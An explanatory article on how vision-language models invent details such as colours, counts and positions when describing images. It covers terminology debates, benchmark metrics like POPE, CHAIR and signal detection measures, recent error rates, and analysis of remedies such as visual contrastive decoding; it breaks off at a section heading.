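# Partial confabulation in model descriptions, and what research on human source monitoring suggests about it

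## What is partial confabulation?

Partial confabulation is an error in which an AI model reports something real but invents some of its details. It is easiest to see in vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. When asked to describe a photograph, these models usually name the main things in it correctly, then add colours, numbers, positions and actions. Some of these details are wrong, but the models state them in the same tone as the correct ones.

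Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites*, give the example of a photograph in which a small aeroplane is in flight and a larger one is on the runway. MiniGPT-4, an early open-source model, described the small one as a "small, white, and blue turboprop airplane" and put it on the runway. Both aeroplanes are in the photograph, but the picture does not show the small one's colour, and the model got its position wrong.

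In a partial confabulation, a model is right about what is present or real but invents some of the details, and its wording gives no sign of doubt. A statement that a thing is present or real ("there is a small aeroplane") is an existence claim, and a statement about its attributes, number, actions or relations to other things is a detail claim. Wang and colleagues use a broader term, fine-grained object hallucination, which also covers captions that name absent objects. The distinction between existence and detail claims also applies to text without images, since a language model can name a real medicine but give the wrong molecular target for it.

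The distinction between the two sorts of claim is not always clear. A red stripe on a tail can be counted as a property of the aeroplane or as a separate thing. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in detecting such errors that divides them differently. Its class "invention" covers objects, properties and events that are not in the image, while "mischaracterization" covers visible content that the model describes wrongly. Misread text and wrong counts have their own classes. Under this scheme, the plane's colours are probably an invention and its place on the runway a mischaracterization.

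Much stronger models still make these errors. In *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), human annotators corrected long captions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote for images the researchers had picked because they tend to provoke mistakes. The share of captions with at least one error ranged from 26% for nature photographs to 90% for film posters.

### How a model writes a description

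Most vision-language models begin with an image encoder, a network that cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). In the most common design, another layer converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words, so that picture and text form one sequence. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about animals and plants, includes 18 open models, 17 of which have an encoder. The exception, Gemma 4 12B, multiplies the raw pixels of each patch by a single matrix and passes the result straight to the language model. In both designs, the language model works from the vectors, so it cannot use any detail of the picture that they don't carry.

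The language model then writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token,

p(wₜ | v, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where v stands for the image vectors and the user's request, and the w's are the tokens of the description. It picks the likeliest token, or draws at random from the likely ones, and repeats. Once the model has written "small, white, and", another adjective is almost bound to follow, whether or not the image vectors favour one. Nothing in this step marks a word as coming from the picture or from habits of language.

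Models acquire the skill largely through caption training, which uses images paired with written descriptions. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of −log p over the words of each caption. A model can lower that total by reading the plane's colour off the image or by learning which colours aeroplanes usually have, and equally good predictions give the same total either way. The content of the captions therefore matters a good deal, and in 2023 Wang and colleagues tried to remedy the problem by training on captions that ChatGPT had rewritten.

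A model's language prior is what it expects from text patterns alone, before it takes the image into account. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a bluebird in flight, taken at an angle that hides some of its markings. The description includes the hidden markings, drawing on general knowledge of how bluebirds look.

One way to measure the prior is to ask the question with a blank image and record the probability the model gives each answer option, as *Seeing is Believing* (2026) does. For one question, the probabilities of the four options were 28.3%, 24.1%, 26.8% and 20.8%, which means the model had almost no prior. The method needs unambiguous questions. If asked for the colour of a dragon fruit, a model may give the colour of the rind or the flesh, so researchers learn little from a correct answer to the blank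 image.

The similarly titled *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) compares a model's answers about photographs with the answers it gives from the text alone. Each yes/no question is paired with two photographs, one where the right answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". Three models of the LLaVA family, a widely studied open design, were 22 to 37 points less accurate when the image contradicted their text-only answer. The effect is large, but the text-only answers were mostly a default "yes" or "no" and reflected little knowledge of the object. A general lean towards one answer and a specific expectation about bluebirds are different causes of error, and an accuracy score alone does not separate them.

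### Measuring errors without being misled

Precision is the share of a description's claims that are correct. Coverage is the share of the true details in an image that the description mentions. A description can have high precision but low coverage. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives the example of the caption "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp", which has perfect precision but omits the cat's markings, the ceramic lamp base, a notebook and the grain of the wood. Any method that makes captions shorter or vaguer can therefore raise precision without making the model better at describing anything.

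Yes/no questions ("Is the man's clothing blue in the picture?") are easier to score than free descriptions, but a model can get perfect recall on them by always answering "yes". When Wang and colleagues asked LLaVA such questions about the presence of objects, it scored 50% for accuracy, 50% for precision and 100% for recall, the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" that it answered "yes". A model that always says "yes" gets these scores on a test where "yes" is right half the time, so LLaVA's false-yes rate, the share of questions with the correct answer "no" that it answered "yes", was also 100%.

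Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates two things that accuracy runs together. Sensitivity is how well a responder tells true items from false ones. Response bias is how readily it says "yes" to anything. With H for the hit rate (another name for recall) and F for the false-yes rate, the usual measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) for sensitivity, and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] for bias,

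where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A negative c means a lean towards "yes". Take a test with 50 "yes" questions and 50 "no" questions, and three imaginary models:

| Model | Hit rate | False-yes rate | Accuracy | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 | extreme lean to "yes" |
| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 70% | 64% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
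| Strict | 50% | 10% | 70% | 83% | 1.28 | +0.64 |

(For the first model z is infinite, so analysts move both rates slightly inward before they compute d′, which then comes to zero.)

The strict model has far better precision than the lenient one and a fifth of its false-yes rate, but it is no better at telling true from false. The differences come only from its higher threshold for answering "yes", which also makes it miss half of the things that are there. A developer who looked only at precision would report a large improvement.

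*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies the same distinction to invented answers in general, which a model may give because it lacks the knowledge or because it asserts too readily. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses a simpler index of bias, the share of questions the model answers "yes" minus the share whose correct answer is "yes". The lenient model above scores +20 points and the strict one −20. Real models can be lenient or strict. On the test where LLaVA always answered "yes", MiniGPT-4 did so for only 32% of the objects that were present.

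### Hallucination or confabulation?

These errors are usually called hallucinations. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that this word implies language models have experiences, because a hallucination in psychiatry is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus. They prefer "confabulation", which in neurology and psychiatry means a false report, typically a false memory, that a person gives without intending to deceive and without recognising that it is false. Doctors see it in patients with dementia, brain injuries or Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking. It is also called "honest lying", including by de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026). The invented material tends to fit the patient's life, because general knowledge of how things usually go fills the gap in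 memory.

*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) collects further reasons for the change. The word "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental illness, and it covers something healthy people also do when they retell a story. Sui and colleagues grant that both words are anthropomorphic.

The case for the term "confabulation" is less clear for image description than for text. De Boer and colleagues find "hallucination" the better fit for speech recognition, where a system turns a signal into text and can output words that nobody spoke. A vision-language model also starts from a signal, so by the same reasoning an aeroplane that appears nowhere in the photograph would be a hallucination. "Confabulation" suits the invented colours better, because the plane is in the photograph and the model fills a gap in the evidence about it with something plausible.

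Machine-learning researchers define "confabulation" in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib answers correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for an answer that stays wrong, with no expression of doubt, under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting tried. Under that definition, the sotorasib error would instead be a "semantic illusion", because the model answers correctly on some runs.

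Partial confabulation depends on neither test, but it shares one condition with Kim and colleagues' definition of hallucination. They count an error as a hallucination only if the model commits itself to it, so "I am not sure but maybe" does not qualify. Many researchers blur this line. Kim and colleagues found that 35% of the papers they audited defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

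Some critics would drop the psychiatric vocabulary altogether because it implies that models have minds. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting", even as metaphors. A metaphor explains one thing by mapping another onto it, and they argue that it fails if the two are too different, if no workable mapping is known, or if the thing used as the explanation is itself poorly understood. They attribute a chatbot's factual mistakes to the normal working of a system that detects patterns and is right most of the time. Confabulation in patients, by contrast, usually involves some loss of function.

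Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, define a model's confabulation as confident, misleading output "generated with the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt". This attributes to the model an intention that nobody has shown it to have. Other terms are not obviously better. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an essay in Scientific American, prefers "bullshitting" because a chatbot produces convincing text without aiming at truth, even when the text is true. The programmer Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, calls even "confabulation" needlessly anthropomorphic and would simply warn new users that ChatGPT will lie. That may work as a warning, but "lie" implies an intent to deceive, which "confabulation" does not.

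De Boer and colleagues take a narrower position that avoids most of this criticism. They write that models resemble people who confabulate in their observable behaviour, since both fill gaps with coherent material, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. In this sense, "confabulation" describes a pattern in the output, and whether research on human memory also explains that pattern is an empirical question. De Boer and colleagues also exclude cases where a model repeats an error from its training data, because the model is then misinformed rather than confabulating.

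### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

A system is accurate when its claims match the world, and honest when they match what its own evidence supports. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. Their own test first elicits what a model believes and then, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it, checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest.

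Nobody pressed MiniGPT-4 to lie about the aeroplane, and its mistake could have arisen in more than one way without any intent to deceive. If the image vectors, degraded by distance, favoured white and blue, the description was wrong but honest. If the probabilities were instead spread almost evenly over several colours, as with the blank image above, stating "white and blue" without qualification claimed more than the evidence supported, and would have done so even if the plane had been white and blue.

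The bluebird is harder to classify. A model that describes the bird as having its species' usual markings has good reason to do so, and will often be right. But the user asked what the photograph shows, and the description presents general knowledge as observation. The problem is where the detail came from, so checking the description against the bird itself would not reveal it.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right over many claims. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Captions seldom include percentages, but their wording also conveys confidence. A caption that states every detail flatly presents them all as near certain, so if one detail in five is wrong, the caption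 is overconfident. A model with equally poor vision could be well calibrated if it hedged the doubtful details, for example by writing "possibly blue", even if it identified no more colours correctly.

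## How are invented details measured, and how common are they?

Researchers test for invented details mainly by asking a model yes/no questions about an image, or by having it write a description and checking each claim in it separately. Recent models still make many mistakes on both kinds of test. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave wrong answers to 14.5% of questions about whether something was present, 23% of those about attributes and 28.5% of those about relations between objects. Other tests give much higher or lower figures, and much of that variation comes from how the tests are designed.

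### Yes/no questions

The best-known yes/no test is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, 2023), which covers only whether an object is present in an image. In the version Wang and colleagues used, a model answers 3,000 questions about 500 images, all of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Half name an object that is in the image, and the rest name an absent object that is common in other images, so a model that guesses from what photographs usually contain will often wrongly answer "yes".

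Researchers usually sum up the result as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This formula does not count correct "no" answers, so it favours models that tend to answer "yes". LLaVA answered "yes" to every POPE question and scored 66.7%. MiniGPT-4 answered more questions correctly (54% against 50%) but scored only 41.3%.

A model could get a perfect score on POPE and still invent the colour of every object. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second test, FGHE (Fine-Grained Object Hallucination Evaluation), to see whether their caption training reduced errors of detail. Annotators wrote 200 yes/no questions about 50 photographs. Of the questions, 98 are about relations between objects, 87 about an attribute and 15 about a behaviour. According to the paper, the right answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for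 the other half.

The published scores do not fit that balance. LLaVA had a recall of 100%, a precision of 56.5% and an accuracy of 56.8%. With 100 questions of each kind, that recall and precision would mean 77 wrong "yes" answers and 23 correct "no" answers, for an accuracy of 61.5%. All three scores fit a test of 139 questions, 78 with the answer "yes" and 61 with the answer "no", on which LLaVA answered "yes" to all but one. The same arithmetic gives 135 questions for mPLUG-Owl and 83 for MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have dropped replies that were not a clear "yes" or "no", in which case the models were not all scored on the same questions.

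These reconstructed counts also make it possible to work out the false-yes rates, which the paper does not print:

| Model | POPE: hit rate | POPE: false-yes rate | FGHE: hit rate | FGHE: false-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 94% | 76% | 84% | 83% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32% | 23% | 63% | 62% |

On FGHE, every model accepted false details almost as often as true ones. mPLUG-Owl could partly distinguish present objects from absent ones (d′ of about 0.9 on POPE) but could barely distinguish true details from false ones (d′ of about 0.07 on FGHE). Its F1 scores don't reflect this difference, because they were nearly the same on both tests (69.9% on POPE and 68.4% on FGHE). FGHE is small enough that it could have missed a modest ability to judge details, but the models clearly didn't have a strong one.

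Wang and colleagues also give F1 for each type of question. LLaVA's ranges from 74% on questions about several objects to 66% on questions about behaviours. Since LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, those differences mostly reflect how often the correct answer was "yes" for each type.

Later models do far better on object questions. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a successor to LLaVA, on a harder version of POPE, which asks about absent objects that are often found with the ones in the picture. Their scores imply that the model answered "yes" for 79% of present objects and only 9% of absent ones. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FREAK*, consider POPE nearly saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them.

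The same LLaVA-1.5-7B was much weaker on details. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, asked it questions of the form "Is the [object] [attribute]?" about photographs in which annotators had recorded the attributes that each object has and some that it lacks. Its false-yes rate was 26% for materials, 33% for an object's state and 47% for colours. A lean towards "yes" explains only part of this, because sensitivity was lower too. Calculated from the published scores, d′ is about 1.0 for colours, against 2.2 for objects on POPE. The comparison is rough because the photographs and the method of choosing false items differ. Two newer small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B, still accepted about a third of the false colours.

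### Checking a description claim by claim

Yes/no questions cover only what the researchers thought to ask. A free description also shows which false claims a model makes unprompted. An early measure of these is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), published in 2018. It compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the image and gives two figures:

CHAIRᵢ = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

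CHAIRₛ = captions that mention at least one absent object / all captions

LLaVA-1.5-7B looks much worse on CHAIR than on POPE. Alqahtani and colleagues report that 15.7% of the objects it mentioned were invented (CHAIRᵢ) and 53% of its descriptions contained at least one invented object (CHAIRₛ), whereas only about 10% of its "yes" answers on POPE were wrong. Much of the contrast comes from the length of the descriptions. If each mention has a 15.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a description with four or five mentions will contain an error about half the time. CHAIRₛ therefore rises as descriptions get longer, even if each claim is just as reliable, so a fair comparison between models has to account for length.

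Training can also change one measure without changing the other. Alqahtani and colleagues trained versions of the model on pairs of responses to favour the response with fewer errors. CHAIRₛ fell to between 36% and 40%, while F1 on POPE stayed at about 84%. On a third test, the trained versions described slightly less of each image, which may explain some of the drop in CHAIRₛ.

Like POPE, CHAIR covers only objects. Wang and colleagues left CHAIR out of their evaluation, citing earlier findings that its results depend on the prompt's wording and are sometimes inaccurate.

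*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to details with a method called Decomposed NLI. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Google's Gemini first splits a description into single claims, leaving out duplicates. It then compares each claim with a detailed reference caption and labels it entailed (supported), contradicted or neutral. In one example, the claim that ducks are swimming in the water is entailed, and the claim that at least four ducks are visible is contradicted.

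The paper prints four formulas:

descriptiveness precision = entailed claims / claims in the description

descriptiveness recall = entailed claims / claims in the reference

contradiction precision = contradicted claims / claims in the reference

contradiction recall = contradicted claims / claims in the description

Descriptiveness precision and recall correspond to precision and coverage. The two contradiction formulas appear to be swapped, since contradiction precision should also be a share of the claims in the description. Yanuka and colleagues also had people rate the claims for 12 trained models, and the results support this reading. For 11 of the models, descriptiveness precision and contradiction precision add up to exactly 100% (81% and 19%, for example), which would not keep happening unless both were shares of the same total.

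Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, work in the opposite direction, from the true details of an image to the caption. Annotators wrote long captions for 300 images and broke them down into 14,965 checklist items, about 50 per image. One item, for example, is whether the caption describes a roller coaster track as purple. A language model then reads the caption, without seeing the image, and marks each item as correct, wrong or not mentioned. The scores are

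precision = correct / (correct + wrong)

coverage = (correct + wrong) / all items.

Coverage in this sense includes details that the caption mentions but gets wrong. If a model invents a detail that has no checklist item, its precision score does not fall.

### Scoring a caption by hand

For example, a photograph might show a green bicycle leaning against a brick wall with a drainpipe. Two loaves of bread are in the bicycle's wicker basket, and a cat is asleep under the bicycle. The reference caption mentions all of this except the drainpipe. It makes twelve claims: there is a bicycle, it is green, it leans against the wall, there is a wall, it is brick, there is a basket, it is wicker, there are loaves, there are two of them, there is a cat, it is asleep, and it is under the bicycle.

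A model writes: "A red bicycle with a wicker basket leans against a brick wall with a drainpipe." This makes eight claims:

| Claim | Type | In the photograph | In the reference caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a bicycle | Existence | True | Supported |
| The bicycle is red | Detail | False | Contradicted |
| There is a basket | Existence | True | Supported |
| The basket is wicker | Detail | True | Supported |
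| There is a wall | Existence | True | Supported |
| The wall is brick | Detail | True | Supported |
| The bicycle leans against the wall | Detail | True | Supported |
| There is a drainpipe | Existence | True | Not mentioned |

Seven of the caption's eight claims match the photograph, a precision of 88%. All four existence claims are correct, as are three of the four detail claims. The caption correctly gives six of the twelve details in the reference, so its coverage is 50%.

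CHAIR would find no errors, because every object is there. Decomposed NLI would put precision at 6/8 (75%), partly because the reference does not support the drainpipe. One claim in eight (12.5%) is contradicted, but the printed formula for contradiction precision would divide by twelve and give 8%. The checklist method would ignore the drainpipe and count the wrong colour as covered, giving a precision of 6/7 (86%) and coverage of 7/12 (58%).

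If the model left out the word "red", precision against the photograph would rise to 100%. Coverage would stay at 50%, because the wrong colour had not counted towards it. On the checklist, coverage would fall from 58% to 50%.

### Why the scores can mislead

Missing details in reference captions, like the drainpipe, have a large effect in practice. The models that Yanuka and colleagues studied included PaliGemma, a small Google model that they had trained further on captions written by Gemini. An automatic comparison with the reference text marked 47.9% of its claims as correct, while people who looked at the photographs accepted 81%. Missing details cannot explain the whole gap, because a claim that the reference does not mention should count as neutral. But the automatic method marked 39% of the claims as contradicted, about twice the share that people rejected. It seems to have treated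 some harmless differences between the two descriptions as conflicts.

The direction of the bias varies. For TinyLLaVA, a weaker model, people rejected 52% of the claims, while the automatic method marked only 38% as contradicted. Both methods still found PaliGemma and LLaVA-7B about equally accurate and TinyLLaVA much less accurate, so automatic scores may be more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often they are wrong. The human ratings covered only 20 images per model.

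Judge models make mistakes even when they compare short answers. The error rates for GPT-5.2 given above come from a metric that combines text matching with a GPT judge and checks each answer against lists of acceptable answers and plausible wrong ones. The metric caught 90.5% of the errors that human raters found, with an F1 of 68.3%. Those figures imply a precision of about 55%, so the raters found no error in nearly half of the answers it flagged. The metric flagged about half of all answers and the raters only about 31%, so the true error rates are probably lower than the published ones.

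Judge models also disagree. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about aerial and satellite images, had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-max judge the same answers. GPT-5.2 found noticeably more invalid reasoning and over-interpretation than the other two. All three found factual errors most often, especially wrong objects and wrong attributes.

The answer key also needs checking. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated questions about existence, attributes, counts and relations from computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. They kept only the 462 questions whose answers they had verified against a complete record of each scene.

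Some labels are more specific than a photograph can support. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B whether objects were steel, and it wrongly answered "yes" in 45.5% of the cases where the object was labeled as not steel. Of these 20 errors, 18 involved objects that looked metallic, and a photograph rarely shows which metal an object is made of. Excluding those 18 errors lowered the rate to 4.5%. The rates for "rubber" (44.4%), "paper" (41.9%) and "leather" (26%) did not change.

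The corrected rate for "steel" is slightly too low. It drops from 20 errors to 2 but keeps the 18 doubtful questions in the total of 44. Leaving them out would give 2 errors out of 26, or about 8%. Bad labels explain nearly all of the apparent problem with steel, but removing those 18 errors would lower the model's false-yes rate over all material words only from 15.7% to about 14.5%.

Labels can also be too coarse. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, the "attribute" class includes wrong colours, sizes and states, but also wrong counts, positions and kinds of object, such as a dog in place of a cat. A single rate for the whole class does not show which kind of detail a model tends to invent.

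### Error rates of recent models

Several benchmarks from 2026 give separate rates for different types of claim. The table below shows the share of wrong answers on three of them. UniHall is the benchmark from *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*. *CDH-Bench* (2026) and the benchmark by Yin and colleagues both use images that conflict with common sense.

| Test | Respondent | Existence | Attributes | Number | Relations or position |
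|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniHall | GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | Under attributes | 28.5% |
| UniHall | Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 26% | Under attributes | 37% |
| *CDH-Bench*, yes/no | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 15% | 4% | 10% |
| *CDH-Bench*, multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 16% | 21% | 18% |
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 50% | 52% | 81% | 61% |
| Yin and colleagues | People | 13% | 16% | 11% | 12% |

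UniHall comes closest to directly comparing existence errors with detail errors. It has about 200 questions on existence, 600 on attributes and 200 on relations. GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher error rate on attributes than on existence. For Gemini 3 Pro the difference was only four points, which could be chance with so few questions, but its error rate on relations was much higher. The gap between existence and attributes was largest in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, with error rates of 9.5% and 28%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both had error rates of about 21% on attributes, so there is no sign of progress within the GPT-5 series.

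These results don't give the error rate for an ordinary photograph. The UniHall team drew on earlier hallucination benchmarks, had annotators select from a much larger pool of candidates, and edited some images by hand to make them harder. Some of the questions are medical. OpenAI and Google have also released models newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The other two benchmarks use images designed to be harder still. Yin and colleagues generated realistic pictures of ordinary things, then used an editing model to change one detail in each, such as putting the red light at the bottom of a traffic light. The existence column in the table shows their results for questions about parts that are missing or out of place. None of the models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 45% overall, while undergraduates who saw the same images got 87% right. GPT-4.1 gave the common-sense answer,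 such as red at the top, in 45% of cases. Counting was its weakest area, although over 90% of the counting questions involved fewer than six things.

Newer models vary a great deal on such images. On the yes/no questions of *CDH-Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 90% of the time when the image conflicted with common sense and 88% of the time when it did not. GPT-5.4 was right 64% and 93% of the time, respectively. Even for a single model and type of detail, the error rate can depend on the question format. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate for counts was 4% with yes/no questions but 21% with multiple choice.

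Scoring rules can produce even larger differences. *HALP* (2026) reports attribute errors of 4.9% and relation errors of 0.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 28% and 27% on UniHall. *HALP* used GPT-4 as its judge and instructed it to be lenient, flagging an answer only if it named something absent, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. The questions also differed, and the two studies may have calculated their percentages from different totals.

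For free descriptions, Liu and colleagues provide the most recent figures:

| Model | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.1% | 68.5% |

Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, has the highest precision but mentions fewer of the details. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets more of the whole checklist right (66% against 59%) but also more of it wrong (14% against 9.5%). Which is better depends on whether a user minds errors or omissions more. The checklist labels each item as an object, an attribute, a relation and so on, but Liu and colleagues report their results by the subject of the image, so these scores can't be used to compare existence errors with detail errors.

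On an image with 50 checklist items, these rates mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro covers about 40 and gets about seven of them wrong. That is hard to reconcile with *DetailVerifyBench*, where human annotators found no errors in 74% of the captions that the slightly older Gemini 3 Pro wrote for nature photographs. The images in the checklist benchmark are often crowded and very detailed, which must account for some of the gap. The judge may account for more. Many items check only whether the caption mentions something, and if the judge answers "no" instead of "not mentioned" when the caption leaves it out, an omission is counted as an error.

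## Are wrong details misperceived or guessed?

When a vision-language model calls a navy jacket black, its language prior may have overridden the image, since jackets are often black. Or the evidence for the colour may have been weak, because the image vectors carried little of it or the network lost it before producing the answer. Suppressing the prior helps only if the model has sound evidence to use instead.

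For a yes/no question, both causes fit into one equation. It is a form of Bayes' rule, which Zhang and colleagues apply to their questions about colours, materials and states:

log [P(yes | image, question) / P(no | image, question)] = log [P(image | yes, question) / P(image | no, question)] + log [P(yes | question) / P(no | question)]

The left side is positive when the model is more likely to answer "yes" than "no". The first term on the right is the evidence from the image, and the second is the prior. A wrong "yes" can come from a strong prior that outweighs correct evidence, or from evidence that points the wrong way. If the evidence is close to zero, even a weak prior decides the answer, and both explanations are partly right.

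### Subtracting the language prior

The best-known remedy based on the first explanation is visual contrastive decoding, which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. They added random noise to photographs and observed how the models' answers changed. One photograph showed a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increased, "black" became less probable, and the usual banana colours, yellow and green, became more probable.

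The method treats the noisy image as a guide to what the model would write without a clear view. At each step it runs the model on the original image v and on the noisy image v′, then combines the results:

p(y | v, v′, x) = softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | v, x) − α · logit(y | v′, x)]

Here y is a possible next token, and x is the request and the text so far. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The number α sets the strength of the correction, where 0 gives ordinary decoding. Leng and colleagues used 1.

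Suppose "yellow" and "black" are the only candidates, and they score 2.0 and 1.8 with the clear image. Ordinary decoding then gives "yellow" a probability of 55%. If they score 2.5 and 0.5 with the noisy image, the combined scores are 1.5 for "yellow" (2 × 2.0 − 2.5) and 3.1 for "black" (2 × 1.8 − 0.5), which gives "black" a probability of 83%.

Subtraction can also rank an absurd word highly because it scores very low with the noisy image. A second rule therefore removes every token whose probability with the clear image is less than β times that of the most likely token. Leng and colleagues set β to 0.1.

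On the POPE questions about objects, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 79.0% to 80.9% on the harder version, where the absent objects fit the scene. The precision and recall for the harder version imply that the hit rate rose from 73% to 83% and the false-yes rate from 15% to 22%. The model gained accuracy by saying "yes" more often, including for absent objects.

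Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, explain why this happens. When given a distorted image, LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly answered "no" to questions about objects, so subtracting those answers pushed it towards "yes". This helps when the model leans towards "no" and hurts when it already leans towards "yes", so accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on one set of questions but fell from 80.9% to 78.0% on another. Simply telling the model to answer "yes" if possible produced similar gains.

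The β rule accounts for much of the remaining improvement. Leng and colleagues sampled each answer at random according to its probability. In an example from Yin, Si and Wang, a model gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% when asked about a mobile phone that is not in the picture, so random sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The β rule removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of the 91.2% probability of "no". The model then always answers "no", but picking the most likely answer would have had the same result.

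These results are stronger evidence against the remedy than against the explanation behind it. A noisy photograph may be a poor measure of the prior, at least for yes/no questions. A more direct test would be to measure the prior for each question and check whether it predicts the errors.

### The same question with a blank image

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test with 3,597 questions whose correct answer is "no", of which 1,690 are about colour, 1,448 about material and 459 about state. They put each question to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which gives 10,791 cases. Each model answered once with the photograph and once with a plain grey image, and the researchers recorded how strongly it favoured "yes" each time:

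δ_vis = logit(yes | photograph) − logit(no | photograph)

δ_prior = logit(yes | grey image) − logit(no | grey image)

They then calculated how closely each margin correlated with wrong "yes" answers:

| Model | Correlation of δ_vis with errors | Correlation of δ_prior with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.755 | 0.177 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.760 | 0.066 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.066 |

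Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual signal explains these errors much better than the language prior does. But the high correlations in the first column don't support this, because δ_vis is the model's final answer expressed as a number. The model says "yes" when δ_vis is positive, and on these questions every "yes" is an error.

The size of the correlation follows from the error rate alone. If a share p of the answers is wrong, and every wrong answer has a higher margin than every right one, the rank correlation is √(3p(1 − p)). The published rates imply that the three models wrongly answered "yes" to 25.5%, 26.0% and 36.7% of all questions. For these rates, the formula gives the reported correlations of 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835. Despite its name, δ_vis also includes the effect of the prior, since it corresponds to the whole left side of the equation above.

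A second piece of evidence has the same flaw. In 278 cases about colour, the model favoured "yes" with the grey image and "no" with the photograph. None of these cases was an error, but none could have been, because the correct answer was "no" and the model's answer is the one it favours with the photograph.

The low correlations in the second column are more informative, because the grey-image margin could have predicted the errors but barely did. Zhang and colleagues also report that a classifier using this margin alone was 58.5% to 59.0% accurate, against a baseline of 57.9%. That baseline is the share of "no" questions in the full benchmark of 6,212 questions, so the comparison seems to show how well the prior can be used to answer the questions, not how well it predicts mistakes.

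The prior seems to affect answers about colours in one respect. Across 49 colour words, those with a higher average grey-image margin also tended to have higher false-yes rates, with a correlation of 0.42. For material words the correlation was only 0.03.

### Which remedies work for which attributes

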